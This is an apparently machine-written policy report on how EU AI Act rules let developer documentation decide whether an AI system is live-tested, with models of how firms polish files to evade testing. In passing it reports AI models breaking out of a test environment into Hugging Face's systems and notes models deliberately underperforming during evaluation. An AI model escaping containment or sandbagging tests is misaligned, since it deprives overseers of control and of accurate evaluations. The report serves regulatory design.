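# Allocating live tests of AI systems when firms write the documents that trigger them

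## Where documents decide whether an AI system is tested

A regulator can assess whether an AI system is safe by reading what the developer wrote about it or by running the system. It can read the documents for every product on the market, but it can test only a few systems properly because each test takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. A common compromise is to read first and test only where the documents fall short. Tax offices similarly read returns to choose which ones to audit. In both cases, the weakness is that the party under inspection writes the documents used to decide whether to inspect it.

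The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, contains several rules under which a firm's documents determine whether its AI system undergoes a live test. This report calls such a rule a *paper screen*. A *live test* means running the system or inspecting it in operation, instead of reading about it. The *file* is the set of documents that a firm gives a regulator about an AI system or model. A file is *weak* if the screen marks it for testing and *strong* if it does not. These labels describe only the file, so a dangerous system can have a strong one, and a small firm with no compliance department can submit a weak one for a harmless system.

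Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI systems and can run 20 live tests a year. The *test rate* is the probability that it tests a system of a given kind in a given period. If it picks the 20 systems at random, these are *lottery tests*, and every system has a test rate of 20%. Tests it assigns because of something it knows about the system or the firm are *targeted tests*. A paper screen targets tests by file, and if all 20 go to weak files, the test rate for a strong file is zero. Firms can work this out, which gives them a reason for *strategic documentation*, meaning choosing what to write, omit or stress in order to change the chance of a test. They may also pay for *polishing*, which turns a weak file into a strong one without making the system any safer.

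*Detection power* is the probability that a test finds a fault when one exists. *Commitment* means the regulator binds itself in advance to a testing rule and keeps to it. A *back-check* is an independent repeat of a measurement that a firm or its auditor has reported.

### Why regulators read first

The main reason is staff. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on and that other firms build into their products. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates these models at 36 people. The Commission's figure is slightly higher. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of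 European Commission’s AI Office*.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook that model developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most risks. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If 36 people worked in nine teams of four, each spending 220 days a year on one risk at a time, they would finish 99 evaluations a year, enough to test about 25 models for all four risks. This is an upper limit because it leaves nobody to read files, handle complaints or design new tests. It might still come close to covering the most capable models, but it would not cover the products built on them. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office responsibility for many of those products.

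Outside observers mostly think the EU AI Office is too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities supervise most AI products, but Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

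Staff shortages are not the only reason to read a firm's documents before testing its system. Testers also do worse work without them. The Code of Practice requires signatories to give evaluation teams the model's specifications, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), relevant training data and earlier test results, because evaluators need these to design a sensible test. Live tests also expose trade secrets and can create security risks, so it is fair to ask for documents before asking for the model. But reading first becomes a problem when good documents are enough to rule out a live test.

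### Provisions that make the file decide

Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid, shared between the European Commission and the member states. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. For both models and systems, a review of documents can determine whether a test takes place.

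Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act obliges a model's developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The next step, live testing, falls under *Article 92*. The Commission's text of that article, as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The first, in paragraph 1(a), depends almost entirely on documents, because it lets the office evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient".

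Article 92 does not define "insufficient". On a narrow reading, information is insufficient only when the developer has left questions unanswered, so a developer that answers everything cannot be given a compliance test. On a broad reading, information is insufficient whenever the AI Office cannot tell from the documents alone whether the answers are true. Almost any file fails that standard, since a document cannot verify itself, so the condition would prevent very few tests. A developer that wants to avoid testing will presumably argue for the narrow reading. The broad one seems defensible too, because the purpose of the evaluation is to assess compliance, not to complete a set of papers.

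The procedure also gives the developer time to repair a weak file. The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, before it evaluates a model. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, and another, about the developer's internal testing and safeguards, before it requests access to the model. A conscientious developer will use these dialogues to explain its system better, but they also let a developer that only wants to avoid a test find out what its file still lacks.

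The first step of this sequence has already happened. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, got additional questions about their special duties. Mätzler infers that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready. Enforcement therefore began with the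 AI Office reading what developers write, and the office would have to use their replies to these letters to argue that a file is insufficient.

For AI systems, the clearest example of documents deciding whether a test happens is Article 77(3), which concerns public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, such a body may send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which must then organise a technical test of the high-risk system within a reasonable time. The European Commission's *Article 77* gives the original wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* prints the old and new versions together and shows that the July amendments did not change paragraph 3.

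Suppose an equality body suspects a hiring program of rejecting older applicants. If the developer's file contains no test for age bias, the body can easily justify a live test. If the file contains such a test and it found no difference between age groups, the body has to explain why the documentation is still insufficient, and its only evidence may be complaints. Before the amendments, the body could request documentation itself. It now goes through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the developer or user of the system where necessary.

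Annex VII adds another screen, before a product reaches the market: assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to certify products. According to VDE, a German technical association, this assessment is mandatory for biometric systems, the first category on the Act's high-risk list, when the developer has no harmonised standards to apply. Most other developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. Under the wording before the July amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and may ask the developer for more evidence or more tests. If the developer's own tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". This is stronger than Article 92, which allows the AI Office to test but does not require it to. But whether the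 notified body is satisfied still depends on how the developer presents its results, and the developer chooses the notified body.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* records. The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems used as safety components in products covered by other EU safety law. Until then, the screens in Article 77(3) and Annex VII will apply to few high-risk files. Regulators therefore have at least a year to decide how to read "insufficient" before firms learn to tailor their documents to it.

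### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The Code of Practice relaxes its external testing requirement based on what a developer documents. Appendix 3.5 requires developers that sign the Code to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The other applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

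The Code builds this second exception in two stages. The developer first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer then compares the new model with it, one risk at a time, and has to meet three conditions:

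- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

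The idea behind the exemption is sensible. Evaluators are scarce, and a slightly smaller version of a well-tested model probably doesn't deserve a month of an expert team's time. The benchmark condition also keeps the models that matter most from being exempted, since a new model that pushes the frontier will normally outscore its predecessor. A model that skipped part of the assessment should not qualify as the next reference model, because it hasn't completed the full process. This stops a developer from building a long chain of exemptions.

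The weakness here is that the developer both writes the file and applies the screen, whereas under Article 92 the AI Office judges what the developer writes. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe", but the Code requires less than proof. Two of its three conditions refer to what the developer foresees or knows, and a developer that looks less hard will foresee and know less. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but the developer sets that too. The same status relieves the developer of publishing a summary of its report on the model, so outsiders have less to check the claim against. If the reference model dates from before the Code, external evaluators may never have tested either model.

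The exemption releases a signatory from its promise to hire outside evaluators, but the AI Office keeps its powers under Article 92 whatever the developer has concluded about its model.

### Incomplete files and admitted risks

Some of these rules lead to testing when the developer's file is missing information. Articles 92(1)(a) and 77(3) are *incomplete-file screens* of this kind, at least on the narrow reading of "insufficient". The Code's exemption is an *admitted-risk screen*, under which an external evaluator comes in when the developer acknowledges that the new model may be more dangerous than the old one. Annex VII can act as either, since a notified body may be dissatisfied because the developer's tests were inadequate or because their results were poor.

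The two screens give developers opposite incentives. Suppose a developer has found signs that its model can help an attacker break into computer networks. Under an incomplete-file screen, omitting the cyber evaluation from the file makes a test more likely, so the developer has a reason to include it. Under an admitted-risk screen, including it makes a test more likely, so the developer would have done better to stay silent or never to have looked. A regulator that uses an incomplete-file screen will receive longer files, some of them padded. With an admitted-risk screen, the files will tend to understate risk, which is worse because they leave out the information the regulator needs.

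Admitted-risk screens are also easy to create by accident. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. It would be natural, and often right, for the AI Office to test the models named in these reports. But if it tested only those models, each honest report would raise the reporter's chance of being tested, while a competitor that kept quiet about a similar breach would face no test.

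A regulator that combines both screens does not test a system if its file is complete and reassuring. A firm with a safe system can write such a file honestly, but a firm that writes well can produce one even if its system is unsafe.

### Routes to a test that do not depend on the file

The AI Act gives regulators ways to select models for testing other than screening documents, and the most important is the second ground in Article 92. Under paragraph 1(b), the AI Office may evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at Union level. It does not first have to find that the information it has is insufficient, so even flawless documentation does not shield a developer from evaluation under this paragraph. The text adds "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel", a group of independent experts who advise the office. "In particular" implies that an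 alert is the typical occasion for an evaluation but not a requirement.

This provision covers only models with systemic risk, so for every other general-purpose model an insufficient file remains the only ground for an evaluation under Article 92. A request for access must also state its purpose and reasons. The AI Office could probably pick models by lottery under this provision if it explained that the draw was part of a programme for investigating systemic risks, but the text doesn't mention random selection, and a developer might well contest it.

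Once the AI Office has decided to test a model, it can demand extensive access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets a request cover the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It may use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings, and in urgent cases it may keep a model off the market on a provisional finding of an infringement.

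Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this breadth in the draft, arguing that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss some dangers, including deliberate underperformance. Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings, but the final regulation provides for neither. The regulation covers only what happens after the Commission has chosen a model to test, and leaves that choice to Article 92.

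General product safety law gives authorities a way to test AI systems without relying on the firm's documents. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* applies Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, to AI systems. That regulation lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections and acquire product samples under a cover identity, whether or not the documentation is defective. An authority that wants to know how a hiring program treats older applicants can obtain the program as a customer would and try it. Article 74(5) allows authorities to use both powers remotely.

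Article 74(13) restricts authorities' access to the source code of a high-risk system, but it doesn't restrict testing. Authorities can see the code only if they need it to assess conformity and if testing, auditing and checks on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Testing is therefore among the things an authority is supposed to try first. Annex VII similarly gives a notified body access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed.

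The AI Office now holds these product safety powers as well. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, as amended, it alone supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that the Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority in this role, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* mentions on-site inspections among them. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model may therefore have the chatbot inspected even if its documentation for the model is in perfect order.

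Two further routes to testing apply to particular groups of high-risk systems. The first covers systems that are under the AI Office's sole supervision and need third-party assessment. The new Article 75(1e) makes the office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests" before these systems go on sale, and the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. The system's category triggers this step, so a firm cannot avoid it with a strong file, although a notified body that follows Annex VII will still begin with the documents. The second route applies after certification, when Annex VII requires periodic audits. The notified body may run additional tests during these audits without first finding fault with the file.

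Information can also reach a regulator without passing through the firm's documents. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These would provide reasons for a targeted test that the developer did not write. They have not always been fast enough to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, as saying that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

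Apart from the assessments that certain high-risk systems need before sale, the routes in this group allow a regulator to test systems but do not require it to test a minimum number, or to reserve a share of its tests for systems whose files look fine. These tests need the same few specialists as tests of systems with weak files, which are much easier to justify to a superior or a court. The regulator with 100 systems and 20 tests could hold all of these powers and still use all 20 tests on systems with weak files.

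## How a paper screen changes what firms write

Using every test on weak files is a good policy as long as firms write their files honestly. To see how much honesty matters, suppose 20 of the 100 systems have a serious fault, and each of the regulator's 20 live tests will find the fault if there is one. When firms write honestly, 16 of the 20 faulty systems have weak files, and so do 8 of the 80 sound ones. The other 4 faulty systems have strong files, perhaps because their developers haven't noticed the fault. The regulator tests systems with weak files first, choosing at random if there are more of them than tests, and assigns any spare tests at random to systems with strong files.

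If no firm polishes its file, 24 weak files compete for 20 tests. Each has an 83% chance of being tested, so the regulator can expect to find 13.3 of the 16 faults among them. A pure lottery would find 4, one fifth of all the faults. The screen finds more than three times as many, and a regulator that tried it on honest files would be right to be impressed.

Now suppose 8 of the 16 firms with a faulty system and a weak file polish the file. That leaves 16 weak files, and testing them all turns up 8 faults. The 4 spare tests go to the 84 strong files, 12 of which now belong to faulty systems, and find another 0.6 faults on average. The total drops to 8.6, and it keeps dropping as more firms polish:

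| Firms that polish | Weak files left | Spare tests for strong files | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 8.6 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 2.6 |

With 14 polishers the screen is no better than a lottery, and with 16 it is clearly worse, because 8 tests go to sound systems with weak files. The developers of these systems have nothing to hide, so they don't polish, and the regulator uses 8 tests where there are no faults to find. If these developers polished too, all 100 files would be strong, and the regulator would assign every test by lottery and again find 4 faults.

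### Why polishing pays

Whether a firm polishes its file depends on what polishing costs. Suppose a firm loses 10 million euros if the regulator finds a fault, counting fines, repairs and lost sales. Polishing the file costs 6 million and fixing the fault costs 8 million. A test costs a sound firm nothing, so sound firms leave their files alone.

Sixteen firms have a faulty system and a weak file. If 15 of them leave their files as they are, the other firm loses 8.3 million on average by doing the same, because it has an 83% chance of losing 10 million. Polishing its file would cost 6 million and remove the risk entirely, since the 23 remaining weak files would use up all 20 tests.

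If the other 15 firms polish, the regulator has enough tests for every weak file, so a firm that does nothing is now certain to lose 10 million. Polishing also costs more, an expected 7.3 million, because the regulator has 12 spare tests for 92 strong files and the firm still has a 13% chance of a test. But that is less than the 8 million it would pay to fix the fault. If only some of the others polish, polishing costs between 6 and 7.3 million and is still the cheapest choice. All 16 firms therefore polish, whatever they expect of each other, and the regulator finds 2.6 faults.

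Counting only the missed faults understates the loss. If firms could not polish their documents, each of the 16 would fix its system, because a repair costs 8 million euros and doing nothing would cost at least 8.3 million. The same screen would then have removed 16 faults before the regulator tested anything. Instead, the firms spend 96 million euros on paperwork, when 128 million would have fixed all 16 systems.

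These costs are invented, and the result depends on them. If polishing cost more than 6.7 million, a firm that expected everyone else to polish would rather fix its system. Many real firms would fix a known fault anyway, because they care about their users or fear a lawsuit. The regulator can also change firms' incentives by raising the test rate for strong files or by changing the rule that assigns tests. But a firm in the example need not be unusually dishonest to polish its file if it sees that doing so is cheaper than fixing the system.

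### Why silence does not always give bad firms away

A classic argument in economics implies that polishing by omission should fail. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties from the same year, showed that a sceptical reader can force firms to reveal what they know. Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, and each can prove its score or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all five are silent, the regulator assumes the average, which is 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average among the silent ones is now 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the developer with 2 does the same. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the regulator can infer that its score is 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

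A regulator that believed in unravelling would treat every gap in a file as the worst possible result and test the system. An incomplete-file screen relies on this reasoning, which holds if every firm has the information, the regulator knows that it does, the firm can prove what it discloses at no cost, and the regulator draws the right conclusion when a firm leaves something out. Each of these conditions can fail for AI systems.

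Ronald Dye examined the first one in 1985. If the reader cannot tell whether a firm has any news, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one that has none. Suppose a safety test always reveals a fault, 40 of 100 developers have never run it, and 20% of the systems in each group are faulty. Then 8 of the 40 untested systems are faulty, and 12 of the 60 developers that ran the test got a bad result, which they leave out of their files. The regulator sees 52 files with no result, 20 of them for faulty systems, so a system with no reported result has a 38% chance of being faulty. If every developer had run the test, that chance would be 100%. A missing result therefore no longer proves a fault, but it is still a reason to test, since 20 tests on these systems would find 7.7 faults on average, compared with 4 if the regulator chose systems by lottery from all 100.

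Requiring every developer to run the test would remove this excuse, but requiring them only to report results would not. Secrecy is another innocent explanation for a gap. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that developers can use claims about trade secrets, or about the risk that others will game their systems, to shield behaviour that harms the public. Because some firms make these claims sincerely, insincere claims are easier to believe.

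The condition that firms can prove what they disclose is also doubtful when they send only a document. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules work only if agencies have the expertise and capacity to verify what they receive.

Readers also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and hid bad news, as the theory predicts. But many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An AI regulator gets very little such feedback, because it rarely learns what was wrong with a system it decided not to test.

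### How a score loses information

A regulator may turn each file into a score, with points for each test and safeguard, and run live tests on the systems that score lowest. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why such a score becomes less informative the more the regulator relies on it. They describe each firm by two numbers. Its *natural action* is what it would do if nobody acted on the data, which here means the file it would write if files had no effect on testing. Its *gaming ability* is how far it moves from that point when a better score brings a reward. The reader sees only the sum:

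score = natural action + (m × β × gaming ability)

Here β is how strongly the decision depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. If all firms had the same gaming ability, the reader could subtract its effect and recover the natural action. Because they differ, a high score can reflect either a good system or a good compliance department. A higher β makes these harder to tell apart because it increases the second part of the sum.

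In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a naive decision-maker looks at data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate it and sets β at 1. Firms respond, the data gets worse, and the decision-maker lowers β until, at 0.7, the rule fits the data it produces. The best β is lower still, about 0.6, even though the data at that point would justify 0.75. In the simplest version of the model, where gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, the naive rule has 87% of the squared error of a rule that ignores the score, compared with 30% at 0.7 and 27% at 0.6. So most of the improvement comes from noticing that firms respond. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 adds less, and the regulator has to commit to ignoring information it could use. A paper screen is close to the opposite extreme from such a low β, since one point at the cut-off can decide whether a system gets a test.

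*Muddled Information* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, adds that when stakes rise, people's behavior reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about how they would act without that incentive. It also shows that giving more observers the same data can make it less useful to those who already had it. Customers, insurers and journalists also read what AI developers publish, so if those documents start to be used to decide who gets a live test, they may become less informative for everyone.

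One response is for the regulator to demand more than it needs. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a firm that can secretly falsify what goes into a test, and find that the best design often sets a stricter standard than the true one. Suppose a system is safe at 50 points or more, passing is worth 10 million euros to any firm, and each point of inflation costs 1 million. If the pass mark is 50, a firm with an unsafe system above 40 can profitably inflate its score and pass. If the mark is 60, a firm with an unsafe system at 49 would have to spend 11 million to pass, more than passing is worth, while a firm with a safe system at 52 would spend only 8 million. The higher mark therefore separates safe systems from unsafe ones, but safe systems below 60 pass only if their firms exaggerate.

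Raising the pass mark works only while inflating a score is expensive. If inflation costs 100,000 euros a point, the pass mark would have to be 150 on a scale that stops at 100. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsification is cheap, the best design deliberately passes some unsafe systems, so that firms have less reason to cheat, and rejects some safe ones. When it is free, the regulator learns something useful only if it can detect falsification.

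Adding more criteria to the score may not help either. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and still keep the compliant ones only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a hiring program must be more than 70% accurate for both younger and older applicants. One model is 90% accurate for younger applicants and 60% for older ones, another is the reverse, and both fail. A provider that assigns each applicant to one of the two models with equal probability gets 75% for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

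### What AI developers leave out of their documents

Regulators do not normally publish the files they receive, so the best available evidence comes from *model cards* and *system cards*, in which developers describe a model's properties, tests and risks for the public. A firm writing these strategically would mostly omit information, write vaguely, include too much material or report results selectively. These practices are all common in AI documentation, but that alone does not show that firms use them strategically.

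A developer can leave out an unfavourable test or an awkward topic. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 models that write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as how the developer obtained its data and treated the people who prepared it. The cards contained no evidence for 55% of the model-aspect pairs, and the average score was 1.77 out of 5. Most of the neglected aspects concerned social and labour issues.

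Vague statements are harder to catch, because a reader working through a checklist will count them as present. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety sections often give general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested for it, what went wrong or which attacks defeat the safeguards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, but often superficially.

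The largest developers, by contrast, publish a great deal. Workroom Productions (2026) counted 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which compares 28 recent cards, puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Much of this growth is welcome, since the newer cards cover risks that the older ones ignored, but it also gives a firm more places to put an awkward result. One person reading 100 files of that length at 250 words a minute would need about 25 working days, not counting time to check the claims.

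Selective reporting means choosing the benchmarks, settings or model versions that give the best numbers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or the sampling settings. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers had provided none.

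A screen can also change which problems a developer fixes. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that knows which statistics an auditor will see most clearly, and shows that the developer may shift failures to the areas the audit covers least. If a regulator scores only the cyber section of a file, developers could improve their cyber safeguards while letting all their other safeguards get worse.

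The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a large overlap can make a test score meaningless. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added new companies, though Meta's drop of 29 points and Mistral's of 37 are probably too large for the new indicators alone to explain.

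How companies earned their points matters more for the design of a paper screen than the average score does. In 2024 the index team began asking companies to submit reports, and the average rose from 37 to 58 in seven months. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The information was useful to readers, but disclosing it didn't make any model safer. In 2025, too, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. A paper screen would reward much the same behaviour, because a firm only has to stay out of the group that gets tested.

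Haste and the lack of a common format could explain most of these gaps, so the gaps don't prove that developers leave things out on purpose. Outsiders in the Evaluation Cards data had no model to protect, yet they omitted more than 80% of the details needed to repeat a result. The typical benchmark in that collection had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and benchmarks do not face live tests. Most people who upload a model to Hugging Face have no compliance staff and no regulator to avoid.

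The studies show that a document's content is closely tied to who wrote it. In the study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the use of safety terms was more closely related to the developer than to the model's popularity or technical features. *ES-Trace* also found that disclosure differed mainly between model families. Developers that disclose more may be more careful, or they may just have better writers. Frankel and Kartik model this confusion, and a regulator cannot resolve it by reading the cards more closely.

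### When paperwork gets cheaper

AI makes it easier for regulators to read long files and for firms to write them. The best evidence of what happens when machines read firms' documents comes from company accounts. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, as investment funds began to trade on what their software found.

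The study used expected automated downloads to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more such readers wrote reports that software could process more easily. An increase of one standard deviation in expected automated downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The study found no such link for downloads by humans.

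The more telling result is that companies changed their word choice. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that count as negative in financial reports, and trading software adopted it. Companies with many machine readers began to avoid those words only after the list came out. They made no similar change for the words in an older Harvard dictionary that human readers had known for years. The timing makes it hard to argue that these companies just had better news to report. In the version they published in 2023, Cao and colleagues added that the effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance and in those with less to fear from lawsuits.

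Avoiding a word is mild manipulation, and it doesn't show that these companies misstated any facts. But the companies had only a word list to work with. If a regulator screens files with a language model, a firm can run a similar model on its own draft and revise until the score improves, at almost no cost.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* offers a more hopeful prediction, that AI agents will cheaply do many of the tasks that regulation requires, including writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. They would also run safety evaluations and search for flaws, which would make some of the real safety work cheaper too. Tasks that need human judgement or a fixed waiting period would stay expensive.

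The effect of AI on a paper screen depends on whether the cost of polishing files or the cost of fixing systems falls faster. Suppose AI cuts both costs in the running example by nine tenths, to 0.6 million euros for polishing and 0.8 million for fixing. A firm that expects the other 15 to submit strong files would now fix its system, because a polished file still leaves a 13% chance of losing 10 million, an expected loss of 1.3 million. But polishing will probably get cheaper first, since it requires only better text, while a repair may require retraining and retesting the model. If only polishing falls to 0.6 million, its full cost when everyone polishes, including the expected loss, drops from 7.3 to 1.9 million euros. Firms that could have fixed their systems for 2 or 3 million would then polish instead.

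Sound firms would also have a reason to polish their files if doing so became easy. In the example, being tested places no burden on them, but real tests take up staff time and expose trade secrets. Once polishing is less of a burden than a test, the 8 sound firms with weak files would polish them too. The regulator would then read 100 strong files, pick 20 at random and find 4 faults, the same number it would have found without reading any files.

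## How often to test: the inspection game

Each firm in the running example weighs the cost of a repair against the risk of being tested, which depends on how often the regulator tests. The regulator decides how often to test based on how many faults it expects to find. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) traces the first serious work on it to the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties.

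In Melvin Dresher's 1962 model, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party, which can count the inspections, chooses a period to cheat in. Michael Maschler's 1966 version lets the inspector announce a plan and commit to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) describes both models and extends them to repeated violations. The standard survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), also covers auditing and environmental monitoring. It includes cases in which the inspected party manipulates the data the inspector relies on, as a firm does when it edits a file to look better.

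### One firm and one regulator

The simplest version of the game has no files. A firm knows that its system has a fault, and can fix it at cost G or leave it. The regulator cannot see whether the firm has fixed it, but can test the system at cost c. If the fault is still there, the test finds it with probability d, the detection power. Finding a fault is worth b to the regulator and costs the firm F. The literature calls F the fine, but here it covers everything the firm loses, like the 10 million euros in the running example.

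Each cell gives the firm's payoff first and the regulator's second:

| | Regulator tests | Regulator does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fixes the fault | −G, −c | −G, 0 |
| Firm leaves the fault | −dF, db − c | 0, 0 |

Suppose dF is larger than G, so a firm certain of a test would rather fix the fault, and db is larger than c, so testing a faulty system is worth the cost. Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always tests, the firm fixes its fault, so the tests find nothing and the regulator would save money by stopping. Once it stops, the firm has no reason to pay for repairs, and the regulator wants to start testing again.

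The only equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, is one where both choose at random. The firm is willing to do so only if both its options cost the same, so G must equal the test rate times dF. The regulator must also be indifferent, so the cost of a test must equal the probability that the fault is still there times db. Rearranging gives:

test rate = G / (dF)

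violation rate = c / (db)

For a regulator that faces many firms, the violation rate is the share of systems with an unfixed fault. In the running example, a repair costs 8 million euros. If the fine is 40 million and tests always find the fault, the equilibrium test rate is 20%, so the regulator's 20 tests are just enough for 100 systems. If a test costs half a million and the regulator values a detection at 5 million (both figures are invented), the violation rate is 10%, which means 10 of the 20 faulty systems are not fixed.

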